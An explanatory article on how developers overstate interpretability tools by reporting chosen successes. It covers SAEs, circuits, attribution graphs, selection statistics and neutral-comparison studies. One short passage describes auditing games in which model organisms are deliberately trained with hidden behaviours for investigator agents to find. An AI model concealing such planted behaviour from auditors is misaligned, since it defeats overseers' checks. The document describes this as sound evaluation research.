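# Task selection and success-story bias when developers test their own interpretability tools

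## What is success-story bias in tests of interpretability tools?

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to find out how neural networks work inside, rather than testing only what they output. An interpretability tool reads or changes a network's internal state to help a person or an AI agent explain or predict the network's behaviour. Success-story bias is the overstatement of such a tool's usefulness that results when people report the attempts in which it helped and leave out those in which it did not. This can happen even when everything reported is true. It happens most easily in a developer-run test, where the people who built the tool also choose the tasks, operate the tool or judge the result.

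### What the tools read

A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence, into an output through many layers of arithmetic on long lists of numbers. The numbers it computes along the way are called activations. Anyone with a copy of the network can record them, but interpreting them is harder because a single unit of the network, called a neuron, often responds strongly to several unrelated concepts. A list of the most active neurons therefore rarely explains much.

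The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a popular way round this. It is a second network trained to reconstruct the first network's activations from a few active "features" in a large dictionary, and each feature should stand for one concept. In its basic form, training minimises ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁, where h is the original activations, ĥ is the SAE's reconstruction of them and z is the list of feature strengths. The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second penalises using many features at once, with λ setting how heavily. Other versions cap the number of active features. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that common caps run from 32 to 150. The features have no names at first, so a person or another language model reads the passages that activate a feature most strongly and uses a good deal of judgement to write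 a label, such as "legal disclaimers".

Other tools look for circuits. A circuit is the small part of a network that, on the researchers' account, carries out one behaviour. The standard example concerns repetition. Given the sequence A B C A B, a language model will tend to continue with C. In a small two-layer model, researchers traced this to two kinds of attention head, a component that carries information from one position in the text to another. The first kind records, at each position, which item came just before, so the position of C holds the information that B preceded it. When the model reaches the second B, the other kind of head looks for a position with that record, finds C and promotes it as the next item. Researchers checked the account by switching heads off in small models and measuring how far the ability suffered. (Attribution graphs, a more recent relative of circuits,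 chart the path from feature to feature for a single prompt.)

### What a test on a real task looks like

A faithful reconstruction or a tidy circuit does not yet show that the tool is good for anything. To find that out, somebody has to give an analyst a job. The analyst might have to debug a model that makes a particular error, edit one behaviour without disturbing the rest, or audit a model for problems that nobody has described in advance. The analyst, who may be a person or an AI agent, does the job with the tool and again, or in a matched group, without it. The simpler method, or the absence of any tool, is the baseline, and uplift is how much better the analyst does with the tool than with the baseline. Barez and colleagues write the version for debugging as a difference of two probabilities:

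debugging utility = P(error fixed | with explanation) − P(error fixed | no explanation)

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, ran a test of this form on odd behaviours that language models showed on ordinary prompts. In one case Google's model Gemma-3-27B, asked to explain an animation script, misstated the range of numbers that a function could return in 26 of 30 tries. When the researchers' pipeline renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30. In the test, an AI agent estimates how likely such an edit is to change the behaviour. The baseline agent sees only the conversation. Other agents may also query an interpretability tool up to five times, but they may only read activations, since an agent that could alter the prompt would simply run the experiment. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that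 the task is a stand-in, because anyone with access to the model could run the experiment directly. Its advantage is that a measured outcome settles each question, regardless of how convincing an explanation sounds.

Auditing takes more preparation, because with an ordinary model nobody knows in advance what an audit should find. Researchers therefore train a model organism, which is a model deliberately given a known behaviour. In an auditing game, one party plants the behaviour and another, who does not know what it is, tries to find it. *AuditBench* (2026) contains 56 such models and an investigator agent that audits them with different sets of tools. The agent's success with each set can serve as a measure of the tools. Models that learned their hidden behaviour from synthetic documents proved easier to audit than models that learned it from demonstrations, so whoever trains the model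 organisms also sets much of the difficulty.

### Twelve bugs and three write-ups

Suppose a team of engineers builds an SAE-based tool for debugging their company's customer-service chatbot. The team tries it on twelve bugs from the company's fault list. One bug makes the chatbot refuse refunds to any customer who mentions a lawyer. The tool shows that a feature for legal threats activates just before each refusal. The team suppresses the feature, and the chatbot stops refusing these refunds. They fix two more bugs the same way.

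The other nine do not. In four of them, the tool returns many features that nobody can interpret. In three, a promising feature turns out to be unrelated to the fault, which remains when the team suppresses the feature. In the last two, a colleague finds the cause by reading the training data before the tool has finished running.

In June the team writes a paper. The three solved bugs, with a diagram for each, fill its eight pages. The team leaves out the four muddles because there is nothing to draw. It leaves out the three false leads because they look like the fault of an early version of the tool, which it has since improved without retesting those bugs. It leaves out the two bugs the colleague solved because they hardly seem to have been tests of the tool. Most people at the time would accept these reasons. Every sentence in the paper is true, and anyone who repeats the three fixes will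 get the same result.

A reader with her own bug wants to know how likely the tool is to help with it. She can't learn this from the paper, which would read the same whether the team had tried three bugs or three hundred, even though a team that tries more bugs can more easily find three good examples. She needs the attempt count, which is the number of tasks, prompts or models on which the team tried the tool, including failures. She also needs the task pool, which is the full set of tasks from which the team drew the reported ones and to which she will naturally apply the claim. Here the attempt count is twelve and the task pool is the company's fault list. The team could have supplied both through preregistration, a dated public record of the tasks, success criteria and planned analysis, made before anyone sees results.

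The two bugs that the colleague solved may be the most informative of the twelve, because they are the only ones for which the team has a baseline, and the baseline did better than the tool. The colleague might also have found the lawyer problem in the training data, but nobody asked them to try.

### Choosing the tasks and operating the tool

Months before the team left the nine failures out of its publication, it had picked the twelve bugs from a longer list. Its members would naturally have chosen faults that an SAE seemed likely to catch, such as a wrong reaction to a single phrase, rather than faults that build up across a long conversation. Even if the tool had solved all twelve bugs and the team had reported every result, a claim about debugging in general would still have been too strong.

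The builders also operated the tool themselves. They knew which features to ignore and which settings to try next, and they had months of practice that a customer would lack. Their success was real, but it was partly due to this knowledge and practice.

The same problems occur in other fields that compare computational methods. According to *A Plea for Neutral Comparison Studies in Computational Sciences* (2012), researchers who introduce a new method sometimes search for a data set on which it beats the existing ones, and may then look for a setting in which it wins by more. They also put most of their effort into their own method, so the comparison is unfair to the existing methods and can't be used to rank them even if the new one is left out. The paper proposes neutral comparisons, carried out by people who developed none of the methods. *Over-optimism in benchmark studies and the multiplicity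 of design and analysis options* (2021) adds that neutral authors should be equally experienced with all the methods they compare. This is difficult for interpretability tools, since the people with the most experience of a new one are usually its developers.

### The complaint inside the field

Interpretability researchers have criticized their own work for this for years. In the 2020 position paper *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Morcos and Leavitt argued that the field relied too heavily on intuition. A researcher finds a striking example, makes a picture of it and tells a story that feels right. They wrote that inspecting pictures by eye can lead to cherry-picking, "intentionally or unintentionally". It also adds to what psychologists call researcher degrees of freedom, the many small decisions about data and analysis that can push a result in one direction.

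Morcos and Leavitt drew their evidence from two episodes. The first involved saliency maps, which are heat maps meant to show which parts of an image mattered to a network's decision. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues reset all of a network's parameters to random values and found that many saliency methods still produced nearly identical maps. An edge detector, which has no access to the network, often produced something very similar. People find edges salient, so the maps looked sensible whether or not they reflected anything in the model. The second episode involved a neuron in a text-predicting network that appeared to track sentiment, a finding that drew wide attention in 2017. Two years later, Donnelly and Roegiest switched the neuron off, and the network detected sentiment about as well as before. The neuron did track sentiment, but it was a mistake to conclude that this explained how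 the network handled sentiment.

Morcos and Leavitt wanted claims that an experiment could refute, and they illustrated this by improving a bad hypothesis step by step. The first version, that "feature-selective neurons are the foundation" of a network's function, is too vague for any result to count against it. The second, that one should be able to find such neurons if they matter, makes only a very weak prediction, because finding some instance of a thing is seldom hard. A strong version predicts that switching off neurons selective for curves will reduce accuracy on round objects in proportion to how selective the neurons are, and compares this with a rival prediction about combinations of neurons. A success story usually supports a claim of the second kind, that the tool works in at least one case.

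In 2023 a safety researcher made a related point in a series of essays that judged interpretability by an engineer's standards. The researcher argued that, without an agreed standard measure, each paper's authors invent their own and apply it to their own method, which leaves them free to keep the measures that make the method look good. Showing the best examples also steers the field towards tools that do impressively in the best case, when safety work needs tools that hold up in the average or worst case.

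The essayist tested this charge on every paper accepted at NeurIPS 2021, a leading AI conference, with "interpretability" in its title. There were four, and the essayist judged that none tied its method to anything of practical value. One claimed its method was superior because its heat maps were "obviously" better than those beside them, but the essayist could not see the improvement. Four papers are a very small sample, one was theoretical and introduced no tool, and a single critic judged them all. Still, including every such paper left no room to pick convenient targets, and the essayist reported the awkward theoretical case and admitted the same fault in an earlier paper of their own. The essays also noted that well-known circuit papers did not explain how the researchers chose which behaviours to study. The essayist suspected that this selection had made some results look better than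 they were, but had no record of discarded attempts to show it.

Larger reviews cover explainable AI, the wider field that includes methods for explaining a model's decisions without looking inside it. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022) reviewed papers from 2014 to 2020 and found that 33% offered only anecdotal evidence and 22% included a study with human users. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) found human evaluation in only 128 of 18,254 papers, or 0.7%. Much of the gap is probably due to method, since the second review counted every paper that a broad literature search returned and relied on keywords to find the human studies. These figures suggest how often readers have had little besides examples to judge by, though they don't measure selective reporting directly.

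Potts (2025) wrote in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* that "the number of success stories is rising fast", while granting that researchers in the field were used to responses ranging from scepticism to dismissal. Sceptics can accept these successes and remain sceptical, because nobody can work out a success rate without also counting the attempts.

The November 2026 survey by Barez and colleagues lists cherry-picking among the unsolved problems in evaluation. They write that existing work often presents results on carefully selected examples or on capabilities where the method does well, and may not report negative results, failures or how many cases the method covers. This is a general judgement, and they don't count the papers it applies to. The next problem on their list is the lack of systematic comparison with simpler alternatives such as behavioural testing,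 which leaves it unclear whether a method has extracted anything meaningful.

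## How much does choosing tasks after the fact inflate a result?

The chatbot team solved three of twelve bugs and wrote up only those three. A reader who saw only the paper would probably guess a success rate higher than 25%. The size of the error depends on how many chances the team had to choose, from drawing up the first list of candidate tasks to deciding whether to submit a paper at all. Simple probability can be used to estimate the effect of several of these choices. Measuring their combined effect in practice requires comparing what developers reported with what other people later found, as researchers in bioinformatics and neighbouring fields have done.

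### Picking from the task pool

Suppose a tool solves 25% of the tasks in its pool, and each attempt succeeds or fails independently of the others. If the developers announce three tasks before they start, the chance that the tool solves all three is 0.25³, or about 0.016. If they try twelve tasks and look for three to write up, they need three or more successes in twelve tries. To get that chance, subtract the chances of no success, one success and two successes from 1:

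P(at least 3 of 12) = 1 − 0.75¹² − 12(0.25)(0.75¹¹) − 66(0.25²)(0.75¹⁰) ≈ 0.61

So the same mediocre tool is almost forty times as likely to supply three success stories. The chance climbs quickly with the attempt count:

| Tasks attempted | Chance of three or more successes |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.016 |
| 6 | 0.17 |
| 12 | 0.61 |
| 20 | 0.91 |
| 30 | 0.99 |

A much better tool, one that solves 75% of tasks, would solve three announced tasks with probability 0.42. That is 27 times the mediocre tool's probability, so three successes on three announced tasks are good evidence that the tool is the better one. With twelve attempts, the better tool would almost always produce at least three successes and the mediocre one would do so 61% of the time, a ratio of only 1.6. A reader who sees only the three successes and doesn't know the number of attempts can't tell which ratio applies. Even a tool that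 solves 5% of tasks would average three successes in sixty attempts. Sixty attempts is a lot of work for a person, but an AI agent could complete them overnight.

Real tasks are not independent. If the three announced tasks resemble each other, the tool will tend to solve or miss them together, which raises the chance of three out of three above 0.016. Announcing tasks in advance therefore helps less when the tasks are similar.

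Choosing tasks after the fact also inflates comparisons between tools. Suppose two tools are equally good, and the difference between their scores follows a bell curve from task to task, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 10 points. The developers of one tool run both on ten tasks and report the three on which their own did best. On average, the largest of ten draws from a bell curve lies 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, the second largest 1.00 and the third largest 0.66. These average 1.07, so the developers' tool will appear about 10.7 points better on average, even though the two are equally good. Reporting the best five of ten would reduce this lead to 7.4 points, and reporting the best three of twenty would raise it to 14.7. If the developers' tool is truly 5 points better, it will appear about 15.7 points better on its best three tasks of ten.

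Whether the edge would reappear in a second test depends on what causes the 10-point variation. The cause might be chance, since language models usually sample their answers and an agent can solve a task with a given tool on one run and fail on the next. If chance is the cause, the three reported tasks are the ones where the developers' tool happened to do well, and its expected edge on a rerun of the same tasks is zero.

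The variation might also reflect real differences between tasks. Perhaps one tool is better at faults that a single phrase triggers, the other is better at faults that build up over a long conversation, and these advantages cancel out across the whole pool. In that case, the developers have reported three tasks that suit their tool, and its 10.7-point edge will persist when those tasks are rerun but disappear on average when new tasks are drawn from the pool. Most cases will involve both chance and real differences. If real differences account for a share ρ of the variance, the edge will average about ρ × 10.7 points on a rerun of the same three tasks and zero on new ones.

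For this reason, an exact replication, such as a repeat of the chatbot team's refund fix, can succeed without showing much about how the tool will do on the next bug. In *Benchmarking in cluster analysis*, Van Mechelen, Boulesteix and colleagues (2018) suggest thinking of data sets as a sample from a population, and ask how to describe that population and whether the sample represents it. Developers who chose tasks that seemed likely to suit their tool will have trouble answering both questions.

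### Tuning, debugging and measuring

An SAE-based tool has many settings, such as the layer it reads, the size of its dictionary and the number of features that can be active at once. Developers find good settings by trial and error, often on the same tasks they later report. Suppose they compare eight equally good settings, and chance shifts each measured score independently with a standard deviation of 5 points. The highest score, which the developers will naturally report, will on average be about 7 points above that setting's true level.

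*A Plea for Neutral Comparison Studies in Computational Sciences* calls this probably the subtlest source of over-optimism, because trial and error is also how researchers turn a promising idea into a working method. Much of that trial and error happens before publication, and outsiders never hear of it.

Developers also treat mistakes in the test itself unevenly. *On the optimistic performance evaluation of newly introduced bioinformatic methods* (Buchka, Hapfelmeier and colleagues, 2021) points out that researchers who get a noticeably bad result from their own method are likely to look for a bug, but will accept a bad result from a competing method. If an SAE returned only noise, its developers would check whether their code had read the wrong layer, but they might not look as hard at the instructions they had given a baseline agent that answered badly. Suppose that two tools each solve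 half of their tasks when set up correctly, and that a set-up error ruins one run in five. If the developers repair every error that affects their own tool and none that affects the other, their tool scores 50% and the other 40%, although they have done nothing a colleague would call dishonest.

The choice of baseline can matter more than any of this, since a tool may beat a weak baseline on every task and still be useless. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, reviewed work that applies machine learning to the equations of fluid flow. Of 82 articles, 93% claimed to beat standard numerical methods, and 79% of those claims relied on weak baselines, according to *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026).

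In *Meaningless comparisons lead to false optimism in medical machine learning*, DeMasi, Kording and Recht (2017) found a similar fault in research on algorithms that monitor mental wellbeing, for instance from phone data. About 77% of that literature used comparisons that ignored the patient's baseline state. For some measures of mood, guessing that each patient is in their usual mood explains over 80% of the variance across the population, so an algorithm can look accurate without detecting any change in mood.

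After settling the tasks and the baseline, developers still have to choose what to measure. *The self‐assessment trap* (Norel, Rice and Stolovitzky, 2011) surveyed 57 papers in which researchers assessed their own methods, mostly in computational systems biology. Most papers that reported the best performance used only one or two metrics. When papers used more than two, most methods did not come first on every one.

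*Over-optimism in benchmark studies and the multiplicity of design and analysis options* reanalyzes a finished benchmark of 13 methods for predicting patients' survival on 18 data sets. Without rerunning anything, it ranks the methods in 288 defensible ways by varying the subset of data sets, the performance measure, the treatment of failed runs and the way of combining results. Eight of the 13 methods come first in at least one ranking, and four others get as high as second. The remaining method, which uses no information about individual patients, gets as high as third.

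Anyone who tried all 288 rankings would be cheating deliberately, so the researchers also simulated more ordinary behaviour. For each method, they changed one choice at a time and kept whichever option helped that method most. Eleven of the 13 methods ended at their best possible rank or one place below it, and eleven of the 13 needed at most two changes to reach their final rank. The choices of data sets and performance measure changed the rankings most.

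### Deciding what to publish

Norel and colleagues note that referees and some journals require authors to compare their own algorithm with others, which makes each author "judge, jury and executioner". Authors whose method comes second have a reason not to publish the paper, or to look for a comparison in which it comes first.

*A Plea for Neutral Comparison Studies in Computational Sciences* illustrates this with an imaginary case. Ten teams have the same promising idea, which does not work. Eight get disappointing results and publish nothing. The ninth sees an advantage by luck, and the tenth adjusts its version until an advantage appears. Both publish, so readers find two papers in favour of the idea and none against. The researchers call the story a caricature, but the lucky team at least is plausible. If each team has a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance that at least one of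 the ten gets one is about 40%.

Even when authors publish a result, they can leave out an unfavorable measurement. McGreivy and Hakim found a natural experiment that shows this in two samples of articles on machine-learning solvers. In one, all the authors claimed that their solver was faster or needed less computation than standard methods. In the other, the authors had good reason to believe that their solver was worse. Both samples dealt with the same kind of equations and reported accuracy against standard solvers, so without selective reporting they should also have reported speed or computation at similar rates. McGreivy and Hakim present the gap between those rates as direct evidence of the bias.

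*A Plea for Neutral Comparison Studies* concedes that most researchers, including its own authors, have more ideas that disappoint than ideas that work, and that a literature containing all of them would be unreadable. That is a fair reason not to publish every idea that never became a method. It is a weaker reason to leave out failed attempts with a tool that developers publish and recommend, because they could report those attempts in a short table in the same paper.

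### New methods in their own papers and in other people's

If these choices favour new methods, developers should rarely report that their own method lost. *A Plea for Neutral Comparison Studies in Computational Sciences* screened 5,100 articles published in seven leading journals between 2010 and 2012, and kept the 55 that compared classification methods on real data. Of these, 43 introduced a new method, and none found it worse than the existing ones. The other 12 compared only existing methods, and five of them named no clear winner.

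Only a little over a third of the 43 papers claimed that the new method was better in general. Others reported similar accuracy with some further advantage, such as speed, and the rest claimed only that the method was competitive. Norel and colleagues got an equally lopsided result in their 57 papers, where they found no author who described their own method as good but not the best.

Neither survey can separate bias from progress. Researchers drop many bad ideas before they write anything, so published methods should often be better than their predecessors. The classification survey also covered only one topic in seven journals, and its researchers used their own judgement to categorize the winners.

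One way round this difficulty is to look at how a paper ranks other people's methods, which is better evidence than how it ranks its own. *The self-assessment trap*, a 2011 post on the blog Simply Statistics, recalls a genomics meeting at which speaker after speaker showed a table ranking their own method first and a program called Bowtie second. The blogger concluded that Bowtie was the best. Each speaker had a motive to adjust the test in favour of their own program, but none had a motive to favour Bowtie.

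This is close to the idea of a neutral comparison, for which *A Plea for Neutral Comparison Studies* sets three conditions. The comparison must be the main purpose of the article, the authors must be reasonably neutral, and they must choose the methods, data sets and criteria in a rational way. Neutrality also calls for equal experience with the methods compared, which a team can have collectively even if no single member does. Boulesteix, Wilson and Hapfelmeier (2017), in *Towards evidence-based computational statistics*, give the example of a study of two curve-fitting techniques whose authors included experts in each.

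By these conditions, a developer's own comparison illustrates that the method works, but someone else should test it. *On "Confirmatory" Methodological Research in Statistics and Related Fields* (2025) similarly argues that claims about a new method in the paper that introduces it are mostly exploratory, partly because the method's creators prefer it and know it better than competing methods.

Buchka and colleagues used the logic of the Bowtie story to measure the bias. They looked at methods for cleaning up raw data from a microarray that measures DNA methylation, a chemical modification, at about 450,000 sites. Dozens of such methods exist, and researchers often compare them. Suppose that method B's developers find that it beats an older method A. Later, a third team introduces method C and compares it with both. That team wants C to win but has no particular stake in whether A or B does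 better, so Buchka and colleagues counted its comparison of A and B as neutral. They also counted comparisons from studies that introduced no method as neutral. Because they compared results for the same pairs of methods in the introducing paper and in later ones, a general tendency for newer methods to be better could not by itself produce a difference between the two sets of results.

Buchka and colleagues found that the new method ranked above the older one in 18 of 19 comparisons (94.7%) in the papers that introduced it, but won 64.3% of 77 neutral comparisons of the same pairs, with ties counting as half. They also counted separately the smaller studies within papers, each of which looked at a different aspect of performance. By this count, the new method won 83.2% of 164 comparisons in the introducing papers and 61.2% of 667 neutral ones.

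Two equally good methods would each win 50% of the time, so the neutral results suggest that the newer methods were somewhat better. The excess over 50% was 44.7 percentage points in the introducing papers and 14.3 points in neutral studies. On the smaller studies it was 33.2 points and 11.2. In both cases, about a third of the apparent advantage remained. This is a rough estimate because Buchka and colleagues recorded only which method won, so a method that still won, but by a smaller margin, would show no loss.

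The researchers acknowledge several other weaknesses. They did not search the literature systematically or assess the quality of the papers they found. The person who extracted the results knew which papers introduced a method, expected those papers to be optimistic, and sometimes had to judge which method won from a blurred or ambiguous graph. Different papers also used the same method in different processing pipelines. Because the comparisons depend on one another, the researchers could not calculate confidence intervals. They present the study as an illustration that the bias is not negligible, and its exact percentages are not reliable.

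*SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result in a different field. It examined methods descended from SMOTE, a technique for data in which one class, such as patients with a rare disease, has very few examples. SMOTE creates artificial examples at points between real ones. In the papers that proposed them, the new methods beat plain SMOTE in 79.0% of the comparisons that had a winner. Independent studies found that the gains shrank when researchers used a strong learning algorithm and tuned the threshold at which it assigns a case to the rare class. Much of the loss therefore seems to come from better baselines rather than from new data. AI agents extracted the results under written rules with checks. The 79.0% may not hold for the rest of the literature, because Intharah and colleagues chose their 76 papers partly for being influential.

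### Swapping the test designs

The cause of the fall from 94.7% to 64.3% is unclear from the figures alone. Nießl, Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) looked for a cause by experiment in *Explaining the optimistic performance evaluation of newly proposed methods*. For each of two jobs, they took two methods that had done well in their own papers and tested each one with the study design from the other's paper, meaning its data sets, competing methods and criteria.

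Two of the methods, PINSPlus and NEMO, sort cancer patients into groups using several kinds of molecular data. A good method should find groups that differ in survival time. PINSPlus's developers had tested it against three competitors on 34 data sets, one for each type of cancer. It found significant survival differences in 25 of them, and in 21 of those its result was the most significant of the four methods.

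NEMO's developers had used ten data sets and more competitors. With that design, PINSPlus did not beat the others on any criterion, and it was among the worst three at finding significant differences in survival. All ten types of cancer were also among the 34 in its original evaluation, where it had succeeded on nine of the ten. Both teams had downloaded the data from the same public archive but prepared them differently, for example in how they treated missing values and how many variables they kept. Nießl and colleagues attribute the difference on these cancers mainly to that preparation, so a task depends on how the data are prepared as well as which cancers are chosen.

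NEMO, by contrast, still beat its competitors on PINSPlus's test design, though by a smaller margin than PINSPlus had. NEMO's developers had taken their own design from a comparison study they published earlier, which left them less room to fit the test to the method, much as preregistration would have.

The other two methods, SFMEB and MBCdeg, look for genes whose activity differs between two conditions, and both teams had tested mainly on simulated data. SFMEB came first in 13 of the 15 settings its developers chose, but last in 17 of the MBCdeg team's 24. MBCdeg came last in 10 of the SFMEB team's 15. So three of the four methods did worse on a design that somebody else had built.

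Nießl and colleagues also swapped the parts of each design one at a time. For both jobs, changing the data sets had the largest effect. For the gene methods, changing the competitors hardly mattered.

Before swapping anything, they had rerun each paper's own code on its own design. The results did not match the papers exactly, and two of NEMO's competitors would not run at all, but the reruns supported the main conclusion of all four papers. Luck on a single run is therefore an unlikely explanation for the later drops, which could not have been predicted from the reruns. The advantages held on the original tasks and shrank on different ones, which is the pattern that real differences between tasks produce.

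The reruns showed that a default software setting had inverted the accuracy score in some of SFMEB's tests. The error had raised the scores of competing methods, so SFMEB had beaten them by more than its developers claimed. The developers had not noticed, which counts against the theory that developers track down every error that hurts them.

Nießl and colleagues tested four methods, each on one new design, and say that this does not allow them to generalise. They could use only papers with public code that ran, which most papers did not provide. They don't assume that anyone rigged a design, because the developers had justified most of their choices and all four of their designs seemed well thought out.

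Favouritism may not explain the whole drop, because the developers might have done better on the same data. Nießl and colleagues knew each method less well than its developers did, and they had to choose settings for data the developers had never discussed. They fixed those settings before seeing any results, which prevented them from favouring a method but also from correcting a poor choice.

Some of the new tasks may also have been ones a method wasn't designed for. SFMEB's main claimed advantage is that it doesn't need normalisation, the step that puts samples on a common scale, and MBCdeg's settings gave SFMEB little chance to benefit from this. Some of SFMEB's settings had only one sample per condition, and MBCdeg's developers had never said whether their method could handle that. Even after reading the papers closely, Nießl and colleagues often couldn't tell whether a method was meant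 for a given dataset.

The gap that Buchka and colleagues found therefore probably reflects a mix of selection, inexperienced users and unsuitable tasks. How much each contributes matters a great deal for judging whether developers report their results fairly, but less for choosing a tool, because the person choosing will usually be less practised than the developers and will have a task that the developers did not choose.

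### The missing count for interpretability

Nobody seems to have made a comparable count for interpretability tools. It would require many cases where developers compared their tool with an alternative and people with no stake in either later repeated the comparison. Methylation research has such cases because dozens of methods do the same job, and each new paper tests several of the old ones. An interpretability paper is more likely to demonstrate a tool on a behaviour its developers selected, using a measure they devised. Later teams then have no reported margin over an alternative to check.

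The percentages from other fields do not transfer to interpretability. The PINSPlus and NEMO teams drew on the same public archive, yet their tasks differed enough to reverse a result. Interpretability researchers often choose the model, the behaviour and the prompts, and sometimes train the model organism too, so they probably have more room for selection than a team that downloads its data. Expertise may also matter more, because labelling an SAE's features takes practice. Independent tests could therefore show a larger drop even if the developers had reported every attempt.

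## Is a hand-picked success still evidence?

Developers who publish only their successes can still tell readers how they picked them and roughly how often the tool failed. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic did this in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (March 2025). They used a tool called an attribution graph to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight commercial model, reasons in two steps, writes rhymes and adds numbers. They called their examples "undoubtedly a biased sample". Their paper is a good case for asking what hand-picked successes can support when developers are open about the selection.

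### How an attribution graph works

An attribution graph is a diagram of the steps by which a model gets from a particular prompt to its next word. Single neurons make poor building blocks for the graph, so the researchers first train a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE. An SAE rewrites activations, whereas a transcoder learns to imitate a block of neurons by predicting the block's output from its input, using a few active features. "Cross-layer" means that a feature reading from one layer can contribute to the output of every later block. The transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features.

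The researchers then run a prompt through the model and record which features are active. Wherever the transcoder's output differs from the original's, they add an error term to correct it. They also copy the model's attention patterns, which set how much information each position in the text takes from earlier ones, and hold them fixed. With these adjustments, the substitute gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. The direct influence of one feature on another is then the strength of the first feature times the weight of the connection between them, and each arrow in the graph represents one of these products.

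Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so software removes the parts that matter least. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues report in *Circuit Tracing* (2025), the companion paper on the method, that this typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by 20%. The researchers then label the remaining features by hand and group those with similar meanings.

The exact match depends on the error terms. Without them, a substitute built with the largest transcoder for a small 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of a random sample of prompts that the original got right without being very confident. Even with the error terms, the substitute could reach the same output by a different route. A graph is therefore a hypothesis, which the researchers test by changing features in the original model.

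### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Given the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Haiku answers "Austin". It might have identified the state and then recalled its capital, or might have memorised a similar sentence. The graph contained the two-step route. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activated a group that promotes the names of capitals. The Texas features and this group together promoted "Austin". The graph also had direct arrows from Dallas to Austin, so a shortcut seems to operate alongside the two steps.

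Lindsey and colleagues settled their labels and groups before they measured any intervention. They then inhibited each group of features in the real model by setting it to a negative multiple of its normal strength. Inhibiting the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but barely affected the features that promote capitals, and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting the "capital" features weakened the capital-promoting group and left Texas largely unchanged. When they inhibited the capital-promoting group, the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

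In the most telling test, the researchers made a second graph for the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas and took the California features from it. When they inhibited the Texas features on the Dallas prompt and injected the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". Similar swaps worked for places that are not US states, but some needed a stronger injection.

### What the researchers disclosed

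Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from these successes, and even there they say they captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. They call their simplified diagrams subjective. In their study of rhyming, they found features for a planned word in about half of the poems they examined. They did not preregister hypotheses or run a blinded comparison.

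"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" defends its case studies as "existence proofs", concrete evidence that a mechanism operates in certain contexts. The researchers suspect that similar mechanisms operate elsewhere but say they cannot guarantee it. They also argue that such investigations are the best judge of a method, just as a microscope's usefulness depends on the discoveries it makes possible. They add that a young field needs descriptive work before it can settle on the right concepts.

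How well this defence works depends on what a reader concludes from the Dallas example. The reader might conclude that Haiku uses an intermediate Texas step on this prompt, that language models commonly reason this way, or that attribution graphs are useful for understanding other prompts.

### One mechanism on one prompt

If the claim is only about the Dallas prompt, picking that prompt from a larger set does little to weaken the evidence. The Sacramento result would stand even if the graphs for a hundred other prompts were uninformative. Selection could mislead here if the researchers had tried so many interventions that one was bound to look right by luck. But the model's vocabulary has many thousands of words, and the swap produced the one that the hypothesis predicted.

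The quality of the test matters more than the number of prompts behind it. Lindsey and colleagues note that some of their checks are weaker than they look. Their interventions hold features fixed up to a chosen layer, so the direct effects they observe before that layer must agree with the graph. They therefore treat changes in the model's output as the most important evidence. These changes support the Texas step but don't show that the diagram is complete.

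The mechanism also seems to exist outside Haiku. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, note that earlier work found similar-looking circuits for multi-step reasoning in Gemma 2 2B, a much smaller model from Google. Ameisen co-wrote both Anthropic papers, so the comparison is not neutral, but outsiders can download Gemma and check the result.

### How common is planning in poems?

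The poem study shows how much harder it is to say that a mechanism is common. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Haiku continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers had expected it to improvise until the last word, but the graph contained features for "rabbit" and "habit" that were active on the line break, before the second line began. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line that led naturally to "habit". When they suppressed both words and injected "green" at one position after another, this worked only at the line break.

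Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in about half of the poems, and they offer two explanations for the other half. The transcoder may have lacked features for the planned words, or the model may not always plan. The tool's success rate alone can't distinguish between these explanations, because it is the product of how often the model plans and how often the tool detects planning. A rate of one half could mean that the model always plans and the tool detects it half the time, that the model plans in half of the poems and the tool detects every case, or that both rates are about 70%.

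The researchers also ran a test on a random sample of 25 poems. They injected "rabbit" or "green", and Haiku ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. A random sample is better evidence than one chosen couplet, but this test shows that Haiku can write towards an injected word, not how often it chooses such a word itself. One of the displayed successes ends in "hare" after an injection of "rabbit", so the percentage may depend on how strictly one counts.

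Nobody outside Anthropic can repeat the experiment exactly, because Haiku and its transcoder are proprietary. Researchers have instead looked for planning in open models, with mixed results. Hanna and Ameisen generated 985 opening lines and had Alibaba's Qwen-3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, complete the couplets. They distinguish forward planning, in which an internal representation causes a later word, from backward planning, in which it also shapes the words leading up to that word. The larger models showed forward planning. When Hanna and Ameisen strengthened the features for a new rhyme at the end of the first line, the models with 8 and 14 billion parameters switched to it about 40% of the time, compared with a normal rhyming rate of up to 60%. But the words before the rhyme did not make the new rhyme easier to reach. These models seem to start the second line with little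 planning and look back for the rhyme sound near its end.

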